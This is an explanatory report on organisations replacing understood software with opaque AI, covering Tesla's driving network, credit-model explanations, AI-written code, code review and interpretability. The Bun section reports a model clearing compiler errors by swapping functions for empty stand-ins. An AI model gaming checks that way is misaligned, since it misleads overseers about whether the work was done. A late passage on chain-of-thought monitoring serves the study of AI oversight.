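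Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, used to contain explicit instructions for situations such as roundabouts. InsideEVs reports that Elon Musk, while demonstrating version 12, said version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that". Tesla replaced the code with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips. Chen, in *Tesla’s New FSD Beta Is a Make-or-Break Bet on AI*, called this the update's one major change. The release notes from January 2024 limited the change to city streets, according to 42HOW's *End-to-End*. Motorway driving followed at the end of September.

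When Tesla replaced driving code with a neural network, it lost the ability to switch off an unwanted behaviour directly. In February 2022 it recalled about 54,000 cars because their software deliberately let them roll slowly through some junctions with stop signs. The feature had stated conditions, including a top speed of 5.6 mph, and Tesla could switch it off. During the version 12 demonstration, the car slowed down at a stop sign but didn't halt. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy remarked that only 0.5% of human drivers stop. The network had presumably copied human drivers, and there was no line of code that an engineer could delete. To correct such a habit, engineers have to change the training examples or the way they score the network, then test whether the car drives differently.

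The gain is harder to measure here than in weather forecasting. Fortune (2025) cites crowdsourced figures in which cars drove 40 miles in cities between critical interventions by the driver, up from 21 in an earlier version. But both versions already used a network in cities, so the figures compare two opaque systems. The motorway figures improved much more, but they mixed results from before and after the switch, and the improvement was smaller when observers counted only the later software. Volunteers also choose where to drive and what to report. Drivers may well be right that version 12 was a great improvement, but no good public measurement exists of how much came from dropping the code.

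Tesla's rivals, including XPeng and Huawei, had announced similar systems by the end of April 2024, according to Futu's *特斯拉大裁员后的豪赌!FSD v12价值几何?*. Tesla has split its development, and Fortune notes that not all of its cars can match the latest version's performance.

Freethink's *Tesla’s new self-driving software throws out its old code entirely* raises the question of what regulators can learn after an accident. Investigators can search written code for the instruction that caused a turn, but with a network they have to experiment, as the loan officer did, by altering the recording to see whether the car still turns. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that cars using the software had run red lights or moved into the wrong lane.

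### Being able to find the fault

Google has the data and skill to hand search over to neural networks, but it had kept much of its ranking system readable. The evidence comes from an antitrust case against the company. In the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim explains that engineers hand-crafted almost every ranking signal, apart from two based on language models. They typically take a measurement and choose a curve that turns it into a score, such as:

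*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (x − t)))*

Here *x* is the number of seconds that people stay on a page, *t* is the time at which the score reaches one half, and *k* sets how sharply the score rises. Suppose *t* is 30 and users complain that good dictionary pages rank too low. An engineer might find that people read a definition in ten seconds and leave satisfied, then lower *t* for dictionary pages. Kim said that Google hand-crafted its scoring so that it would know what to fix when something broke. He thought Microsoft's heavier use of machine learning made its search engine harder to fix.

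Kim works for a competitor of Microsoft, and Google had an interest in stressing how much work had gone into its signals because it was trying to avoid sharing data with rivals. But his colleague Pandu Nayak gave a similar account in the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). He opened an internal tool that showed each result's score on every main signal. Google had also found that it could break down the output of DeepRank, one of its language-model signals, into parts that resembled the traditional signals, and that combining the two kinds improved results. This arrangement may not last, because Nayak said Google was rethinking search from the ground up, with a larger role for language models. He named their computing time as one consideration.

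### Cost, speed and repeatable answers

Some businesses have strict limits on computing time. In Kuaishou's main app, the model that proposes the final order of videos has 30 milliseconds before the system drops the request, which is too short for a large language model to write a sentence. But small networks can be very fast. According to *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026), Kuaishou's advertising system handles more than 500 requests a second on one processor and answers each within a tenth of a second. Its basic model has 160 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the largest language models.

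The need for speed therefore rules out large models more than opaque ones. The system people understand isn't always cheaper, either. Kuaishou found that one network cost less than its many-staged pipeline. The old system has a clear advantage only where it is simple. A PID controller needs a few multiplications and runs on a very cheap chip, so replacing it with even a free neural network would save almost nothing.

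Organisations also want a system to give the same answer each time it is run on the same case. If the woman with the leaky roof disputes her refusal three years later, the lender can run the old scorecard again and get 555 points. A rented language model may give a different answer even within the same afternoon, because the software picks words partly at random. The supplier may also have withdrawn that version by the time of the dispute. A company that keeps its own network can avoid most of these problems. X, for example, designed its ranking model so that a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts the model processes at the same time.

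Certification is a higher barrier. Aviation authorities accept a standard called DO-178C for aircraft software, which requires developers to trace their code to written requirements and, for the most critical functions, show that their tests have exercised every condition in every decision. They can do this for a rule that lowers the nose when the aircraft flies too slowly. In a neural network, no weight corresponds to a requirement. The network also performs much the same multiplications on every input, so a single test can exercise all of its code and show almost nothing about whether it works correctly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been developing other ways to approve machine learning, starting with systems that assist people.

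### The duty to give reasons

Regulation B requires US lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons, and its official commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The rule doesn't ban any type of model, but it is hard to pick out the main reasons from boosted trees, or to confirm that the reasons a language model gives are the real ones. This encourages lenders to keep the final decision in a scorecard and use opaque systems around it, for marketing or fraud checks.

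The EU's AI Act draws a similar line. It treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Suppliers have to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and people have to be able to oversee them. The Act also entitles people to an explanation of such a system's role in certain decisions about them. These high-risk duties don't yet apply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

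In the meantime, European lenders owe explanations under data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A lender that published all 500 of its boosted trees would presumably fail this test too.

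These duties affect only some decisions, and firms worry less about opacity than regulators do. In the Cambridge survey, 78% of regulators rated explainability as critical or important to their aims. Half of the firms had adopted methods for explaining their models, and only 37% saw opacity as an operational risk.

### Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

Lenders would have little reason to choose an opaque model if an explainable one were always as accurate. Rudin argues that it usually is, provided the data come in meaningful columns. She calls the idea of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth.

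Part of her evidence is the three-rule model of re-arrest, which predicts about as well as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, got a similar result with a formula using only age and number of previous convictions. It was right about 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't prove that simple models can match the best machine learning. Better evidence is that the short rule lists also did about as well as random forests and boosting on the same data.

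Rudin also argues more generally that many different models often fit a set of data almost equally well, and that the larger this group is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read. She adds that an analyst who can read a model may notice that it uses a badly recorded column, correct the data and train a more accurate model.

Neither point guarantees success in a particular case. A readable model may exist but take an expert weeks to find, whereas boosted trees work well almost immediately. A statistically negligible difference in performance can also be worth money. If a lender makes a million loans and loses £3,000 on each default, a model that avoids defaults on another 0.2% of the loans saves £6 million. Rudin herself points out that companies can profit from keeping a model secret, and better readable models would not change that.

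People may also understand supposedly readable models less well than Rudin assumes. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this with models for two public-policy problems, measuring how well people could anticipate and question a model's outputs. It found that opaque models could be as explainable to users as interpretable ones, and that extra information about a model sometimes confused people. These findings are a serious objection if the aim is to help a busy official, but less serious if the aim is to let an auditor check the whole model.

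Recent benchmarks mostly support Rudin on accuracy. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven common machine-learning models with seven generalised additive models on 20 sets of tabular data. An additive model works like a scorecard with a smooth or stepped curve for each characteristic in place of a few bands:

*z = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …*

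People can plot each curve and see, for example, how the score falls as credit use rises. Some versions add terms for pairs of characteristics. With such a term, the lender in the roof example could state its general policy on high credit use combined with a missed payment, which it couldn't do with several hundred trees. After 68,500 runs, Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But an additive model with 60 curves and dozens of pairs would still take a long time to read.

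Neural networks long had trouble beating boosted trees on tabular data. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) found that trees remained ahead on 45 medium-sized datasets. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 methods on 176 datasets. On many of them, the difference between neural networks and boosted trees was negligible, or mattered less than lightly tuning the trees.

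That has started to change. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model for tables, TabPFN, on millions of artificial datasets. Given a new table of up to 10,000 rows, it predicted better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, also found that such models excelled on smaller datasets, and that other neural networks had caught up with boosted trees when given enough computing time. Analysts have often been content with a simple formula for small tables, so Rudin's argument may be hardest to defend there. These results don't show that the extra accuracy matters to a given business, and she still seems right that a lender or a court should try an interpretable model first. Her claim about tables is much less helpful for photographs, speech and free text, which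 have no meaningful columns.

### How far replacement has gone

Organisations have gone furthest in replacing systems they understand in recommendation. A company can test a new model on live users within a week, a poor suggestion does little harm, and platforms seldom have to justify one. Tesla has gone about as far with its driving software, although mistakes there can kill. Its written rules handled driving badly, and it could replace them without waiting for a regulator's approval because US carmakers certify their own vehicles.

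Weather forecasting, web search and consumer credit have partly replaced the systems people understand. ECMWF's neural network often forecasts better than its physics model but needs that model to start. In early 2025, Google was combining hand-made and learned signals and planning to rely more on language models. In UK finance, boosted trees were still nearly twice as common as foundation models in 2024. Lenders that must explain their decisions to customers have good reason to keep making those decisions with a model people can understand.

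Organisations have barely begun to replace systems where a written rule defines the right answer. Tax law determines what an American owes, so a network trained on old tax returns could at best match the IRS's rule engine, and would sometimes get it wrong. Payroll and interest on savings are similar. Most heating valves and factory pumps don't need a network either, because PID controllers already run them well enough.

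## Does software written by AI count as understood?

A language model can also write rules instead of replacing them. Suppose the garden-tool firm asks one for a new postage program and gets 300 lines of code, which the firm can run without the model. Two of those lines charge £4 for parcels under 2 kg and £7 for parcels over 2 kg. A parcel of exactly 2 kg meets neither condition, so it goes out free. Anyone who reads those lines can see the mistake, even though nobody can fully explain why the model wrote them that way.

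People could derive every output from the program's rules, so it isn't opaque in the way a neural network is. But if the firm's staff never open the file, they can't predict where the program will fail, and they will probably learn about the free postage from their accounts. A program that people could read but haven't fits neither category in a simple division of systems into well-understood and opaque.

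A program written by AI can go into use without anyone ever having followed its logic. Many firms already run old programs that none of their current staff have read, but the people who wrote those programs had to follow the logic to write them.

### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (Singh, *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*). The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai was counting code that engineers had approved, but his figure doesn't show how closely they read it.

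Google doesn't seem to have published a newer figure. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still used the April figure on 21 October. A day later, Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google* (2026) reported that Pichai no longer considers the percentage relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Such claims deserve some caution, since Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed reports in 2025 that the share had already reached 90%. An Anthropic spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90% in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

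Outside the leading AI companies the figures are lower, though each one measures something different:

| Where | AI's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code that engineers approved |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Code merged into the company's codebase |
| 1,149 professionals in a survey by the software company Sonar | 42% on average | Code they contributed in 2025 that AI generated or significantly assisted, by their own estimate |
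| US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub | About 29% | Functions in the language Python |

None of these figures is a share of the software in use, most of which is older. If a company with ten million lines of code adds another million in a year and AI writes 75% of the new lines, AI has written about 7% of the code the company now runs.

The amount of AI-written code an engineer has to read depends on total output as well as AI's share of it. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the engineer wrote about 1.6 times the 2024 daily amount and had about 6.4 times the 2024 amount of Claude's code to read.

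### Moving Bun to another language in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a language called Zig, in which programmers have to release memory themselves. His team kept fixing crashes and leaks caused by code that released memory twice or not at all. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before a program can run.

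*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move all 535,496 lines of Bun to Rust in 11 days in May. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model, so Sumner had an interest in a good result, but he published the failures in detail.

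Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how patterns in Zig should translate into Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, he ran up to 64 copies of the model at once. One copy translated a file, two more looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. When Sumner noticed a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions rather than the code. One such mistake was clearing compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty stand-ins.

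The main safeguard was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so worked on either version. On Linux it ran 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version after it passed the suite on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted.

He read much less of the code than he tested. He went through the translation guide, watched the model's output for problems, and checked that the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies. He also read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original, but doesn't say what share. The port added about a million lines, and someone reading 500 lines an hour for eight hours a day would cover about 4% of them in 11 days.

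Even so, the result seems to work well. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, and 19 known bugs that the port introduced, all of which have since been fixed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since June. To check this, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files.

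The new bugs show what can go unnoticed in unread code. One line of the Zig version added a file to a list as part of an error check. The closest equivalent in Rust looks almost identical, but the compiler leaves it out of released versions, so the file was never added. Elsewhere the model had set a size to 64, which it described in a comment as a placeholder. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. Engineers found and corrected the lines responsible for both bugs, which Tesla's engineers could not do when their network let a car roll past a stop sign.

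Bun was also an unusually favourable case. The old code defined what the new code should do, and the team knew the old code well. Sumner argues that anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one, because the translation follows it so closely. A company that asks a model for a new product has no original to compare it with, and often no test suite either.

### Reviewers can't keep up

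Software companies usually rely on review so that at least two people look at each piece of code. A developer submits a set of proposed changes, called a pull request, and a colleague approves it or asks for corrections.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that announced in June 2025 that it aimed to double its merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the monthly average per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

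AI may not account for all of the increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5, but developers chose when to start and how much to use it.

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests before the change, this works out roughly as follows:

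| What human reviewers did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the request and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

Reviewers were commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number that no one reviewed had grown ninefold. The typical request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61. Automated reviewers did much of the missing review, and the share of requests they covered rose from about 19% to 84%.

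By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. When He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get through review. The decline in human review therefore came from the volume of code rather than from leniency towards AI.

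The code didn't obviously get worse. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that their measures miss many defects, service failures and long-term maintenance problems. The old system didn't guarantee understanding either, since reviewers were already approving half of all requests without comment.

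This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, so its experience may be extreme. Open-source projects show a milder version of the pattern. The 2026 paper *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* analysed projects at 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of pull request.

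In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers described fatigue and said that reviews had become shallow or didn't happen. Those who used AI to help review code reported about as much difficulty keeping up as those who didn't. One company, StrongDM, prohibits human review and instructs its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

### Do people understand what they build with AI?

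A developer who works with AI might still learn how the program works by directing and correcting the model. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested this with 52 mostly junior programmers. Each wrote two short pieces of code with a Python library they had never used, and the researchers randomly gave half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the coding about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

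People in the AI group who asked for explanations did much better than those who let the assistant write everything. That comparison is weaker evidence, because participants chose how to use the assistant and the more curious programmers may have asked more questions.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026) tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to change. Some of its 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and others then modified the result without AI. The second group worked about as fast and as well on the AI-assisted code as on the rest. *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) had a less reassuring result, and He and colleagues also cite it as evidence that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of code and their ownership of it.

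These findings are compatible. A newcomer may find AI-assisted code no harder to work on than any other, while the person who had it written knows less about it than an author normally would. But both experiments with quizzes or follow-up work used small tasks, so they don't show how well a team would understand a large product after two years of building it this way.

### Proving a property of code no one has read

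Testing checks a program on particular inputs. Someone who tried the postage program on parcels of 1, 3 and 10 kg would find nothing wrong. Formal verification instead uses logic to prove that a program has a stated property for every possible input. The garden-tool firm might state this one:

*for every weight w above 0 kg, postage(w) is at least £4*

A verification tool translates the program into logic and checks each path it can take. The postage is £4 if *w* is below 2 and £7 if *w* is above 2, so the property holds in both cases. If *w* is exactly 2, neither line applies and the postage is £0, so the proof fails and the tool can report 2 kg as the failing case. If the model then changes "over 2 kg" to "2 kg or more", the two remaining cases cover every weight and the proof succeeds.

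Nobody at the firm has to read the 300 lines to rely on this result. They don't have to trust the model either, even if it wrote both the program and the proof, because an ordinary program checks the proof and rejects any invalid step.

They do have to read the property, though, and this one is too weak, because a program that charged £400 for every parcel would satisfy it. The firm could instead require a charge of exactly £4 below 2 kg and £7 from 2 kg upwards. But if the courier raised its charge for heavy parcels to £9 last month, the proof would remain valid and the firm would lose £2 on each one, so somebody still has to compare the property with the courier's price list. Similarly, a proof could have guaranteed that Robodebt divided every annual income by 26 correctly, but the debts would still have been unlawful.

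Verification saves the most reading when the property being verified is much shorter than the program. A fast sorting program can run to hundreds of lines, but it has only two requirements: its output must be in order and must contain exactly the same items as the input. If someone forgets the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

The Rust compiler automatically does limited verification. In ordinary Rust code, it guarantees that a program never uses memory after releasing it, whether or not a person has read the code. Sumner reports that about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers must ensure part of this themselves, often to call older C or C++ code. The guarantee holds only if those blocks are correct. Because it covers only memory, the compiler accepted both the missing list entry and the stand-in number.

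Proving that a large program does everything it should has taken a lot of work. In 2009 the developers of seL4, the core of a small operating system, reported a proof for about 8,700 lines of code that had taken roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, Bun's original code would take more than 1,200 person-years. AI could sharply reduce this work, because a model can try thousands of proofs and a proof checker will reject the bad ones. AI helps less with deciding what to prove, because people can define a sorted list precisely, but not a helpful search page or a fair reply to a complaint.

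### More tools people can check, or more code than they can follow?

Cheap programming could increase the share of work that people understand. The garden-tool firm's chatbot handles 28,000 of its 40,000 monthly automated decisions. Suppose 8,000 of those are replies to customers asking where their parcel is, and the firm has a model write a simple program to look up the answers instead. The opaque share of decisions would fall from 70% to 50%. A few years ago the firm might have left these questions to the chatbot because a programmer cost too much.

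The understood share rises by the same 20 points only if someone reads the new program. An employee could read a short lookup program in an afternoon, or check a few simple properties by machine. The evidence from larger companies is less encouraging, because the amount of code has grown much faster than people's capacity to review it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the share they commented on nearly halved. Comments are only a rough guide to understanding, but they suggest that people there understood more code in total and a smaller proportion of it.

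The evidence therefore better supports the pessimistic reading for new code at companies that use AI heavily. Nobody seems to have measured how often firms use AI to write a readable program for work that an opaque system would otherwise do, so the optimistic reading is plausible but mostly untested.

Unread code is still a milder problem than an opaque model. A company can pay an engineer to read a program when something goes wrong, as Bun's team did with its 19 new bugs, but no one can currently explain a large language model in full. Reading the program gets harder with time, however. The reason for a rule may have been recorded only in an instruction to the model that nobody kept, and developers who never learned how the program works will take longer to find the fault.

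It makes sense to count unread AI-written programs separately. They fit neither with the opaque systems, because people could understand them, nor with the well-understood ones, because the organisation doesn't yet understand them. They are most like the rented scorecard that is opaque to its user, except that the user of an AI-written program has the code and could read it.

Surveys of AI use would mostly miss software written by AI, as they miss other ordinary software. A bank that had a language model write its interest calculations would probably report the coding assistant but not the finished program, even if nobody at the bank had read the code.

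## Can research or testing make opaque systems understood?

An engineer can understand an unfamiliar program by reading its code, but reading a neural network's weights reveals only a long list of numbers. Researchers can try to understand a network by working out which inputs affected an output, looking for meaningful patterns in its internal calculations, or reading the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. They can also test whether a system does its job without explaining how it works.

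### Dividing the blame among the inputs

Many firms explain a model's output by attributing a share of it to each input. The usual method comes from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members.

In the roof-loan example, the boosted trees gave the applicant a *z* of 2.2, which was 1.6 below that of a borrower with low credit use and no missed payments. How much of the gap was due to each factor depended on which was added first. The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over all possible orders:

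*φᵢ = sum over all S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]*

Here *n* is the number of inputs and *S* is any group of inputs that leaves out input *i*, including the empty group. *v(S)* is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the others have those of the comparison borrower. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs it is always one half:

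| | Effect if added first | Effect if added second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High credit use | 3.5 − 3.8 = −0.3 | 2.2 − 3.3 = −1.1 | −0.7 |
| Missed payment | 3.3 − 3.8 = −0.5 | 2.2 − 3.5 = −1.3 | −0.9 |

The two values add up to the whole gap of −1.6. The lender would list the missed payment first in its letter. A model with 60 inputs has more than 10¹⁸ possible groups of inputs, so the software has to use shortcuts or a sample of the groups.

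Of the firms using AI in the 2024 UK survey, 64% used Shapley values and 72% used a general ranking of the inputs, according to the Bank of England. More than half used three or more explanation methods.

### What Shapley values leave out

Suppose another lender has a simpler model, which subtracts 0.7 for high credit use and 0.9 for a missed payment, whatever else is in the file. It also gives the applicant a *z* of 2.2, with the same Shapley values. But if she pays down her cards, the simple model raises her *z* to only 2.9, below the cut-off of 3.2, while the boosted trees raise it to 3.3 and she gets the loan. The values are correct for both models, but she can't tell from them whether paying down her cards would get her the loan. They summarise a few of a model's outputs, not the steps that produce them.

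Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose a third lender's model uses only the share of credit limits in use, and gives a *z* of 3.8 for low use and 2.8 for high use. The lender's files also record whether a borrower has a maxed-out card. Half of all borrowers have high use, and the same half has a maxed-out card. The average *z* is 3.3, so the *z* of an applicant with high use is 0.5 below average.

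To find the effect of the maxed-out card alone, the software has to fill in some value for credit use. If it draws that value from other borrowers with maxed-out cards, credit use is always high and the card gets half the blame, −0.25, although the model ignores the card. If the software draws from all borrowers, the card correctly gets zero, but half of the cases it runs then describe people with a maxed-out card and low credit use, who don't exist. That doesn't affect the explanation here, but a model that used both columns might give nonsense results for such people, which would affect its explanation.

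Shapley values also describe the model rather than the borrower. The applicant may have lost her job, which caused both the high balances and the missed payment. If she borrows from her sister to pay off her credit cards, her *z* goes up, but she is no more likely to repay.

All of this is harder with a language model that reads 40 pages of bank statements and letters. Its input is thousands of tokens long, and a letter with half its words removed is unlike any the lender will receive.

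### Finding concepts inside a language model

Interpretability research examines what happens between the input and the output. For each token of text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than the token itself. By the last layer, the software can turn the list directly into scores for possible next tokens.

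Researchers first look for features, which are patterns in the list that correspond to something a person can name. A concept such as lightning seldom has its own number, so they look for a combination of numbers. They can record the list when someone asks the model about lightning, then subtract the average list for a hundred other subjects. They can also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list from a few patterns in a large catalogue. They then work out what each pattern means by reading the texts in which it is active.

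Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method they call the Jacobian lens. It picks out patterns that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. Apart from a rescaling step, the calculation is:

*word scores = W × J × h*

*h* is the list of numbers at some layer. *J* describes how small changes to *h* affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand texts because a pattern might lead to a certain word in one text by coincidence. *W* turns the final layer into a score for every token.

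Suppose the list contained only two numbers, 2 and 1. Each unit of the first adds 3 points to the score of "spider", and each unit of the second adds 3 points to the score of "ant". The scores are 6 and 3, so the researcher sees "spider" ranked first.

The next step is to trace how the features lead to an output. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answered "8". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens found it partway through the layers. In another test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens found "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

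A pattern can accompany a calculation without affecting it, so the researchers also changed the patterns to see whether the answers changed. In the two-number example, they would swap the 2 and the 1, so that "ant" scored 6 and "spider" 3, changing nothing else. When they swapped the real patterns for "spider" and "ant", the model answered "6", the number of legs on an ant. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Swapping patterns gives stronger evidence than a Shapley value because it tests a step inside the model.

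### How much of the model this explains

The researchers tested the exchange more widely by having the model think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Exchanging the lens's patterns moved the substitute into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. They then split the full pattern for each concept into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. The first part typically contained only 6% or 7% of the pattern's variance, a measure of its activity. Yet exchanging that part alone worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

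The lens's patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's overall activity, and only about 25 were active at a time. Their share of the variance doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior they explain. When the researchers removed the most active patterns, accuracy on problems that need several steps fell to near zero, but the model still answered multiple-choice questions and picked facts out of passages about as well as before.

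The lens is therefore informative about some kinds of reasoning but shows little of the processing behind ordinary fluent writing. In one test, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French but, when asked, continued the passage in good Spanish.

Even where the lens works well, it gives a list of concepts rather than a full account of how the model reached its output. For example, "ERROR" appears in the list when the model reads code containing a bug that nobody has pointed out. A programmer can learn that the model has detected something, but not how it did so or which bugs it would miss. People understand more of the model than they did, but it is still opaque in the strict sense.

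Gurnee and colleagues say the lens captures the underlying structure "only approximately and incompletely". In its basic form, it finds only concepts that fit into a single token. Its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and they can't rule out that it misses something there. The team worked mainly with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeated key experiments on two others.

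Anthropic was studying its own product, but it has released the code so that others can check the method. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the paper, reproduces a small example on an open model. Using the lens requires the model's weights, which a bank renting a model over the internet doesn't have. The bank can still experiment with the model's inputs, but only the developer could look for "gambling" inside it.

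### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model judging the roof loan might write that the applicant spends $400 a month on betting and that this makes her a risk. If the decision depends on that text, a loan officer can learn a lot from reading it, without any mathematics.

Some evidence suggests that a model's written working can contribute to its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens's patterns, performance on school maths problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They think the written steps replaced work that the model would otherwise have had to do internally. But written reasoning may also be incomplete, since the model that calculated 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting didn't write down any of the calculation.

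In a 2025 paper, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere described written reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they were mainly worried that other companies would follow OpenAI's example, go further, and eventually build models whose reasoning people can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

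For now, a model's written reasoning is probably the most convenient way for most users to understand what it does. Users have good reason to investigate a worrying passage, but reassuring passages are weaker evidence because users can't tell what the model left out.

### Testing without explaining

A firm can learn how often a system fails without knowing why. Suppose the garden-tool firm checks 3,000 randomly chosen chatbot replies and finds no serious mistakes. If the true rate of serious mistakes is *p*, the chance of getting *n* good replies in a row is:

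*(1 − p)ⁿ*

For 3,000 replies, this chance drops to 5% when *p* is 0.1%. The firm can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one reply in a thousand contains a serious mistake. The chatbot sends 28,000 replies a month, so up to 28 of them could still contain one, which is probably acceptable for a firm selling shears.

Unlike research on the model alone, such a test covers the whole product, including the documents the model receives and the rules that limit its refunds. The firm can repeat the test on a competing product and compare the two, even if neither supplier discloses how its product works.

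But a test of this size reveals almost nothing about rare failures. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one reply in a million is disastrous, the firm would need about three million good replies in a row, which would take nine years at its present volume. A random sample also doesn't show how often the chatbot will fail when customers try to trick it. A customer can try hundreds of wordings until one produces a refund, so a failure that almost never happens by chance may happen every day.

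Testing also depends on being able to recognise mistakes. ECMWF can check its weather network within days, but a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. It never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If its model wrongly refuses everyone who writes clumsy English, the losses on its approved loans won't show this.

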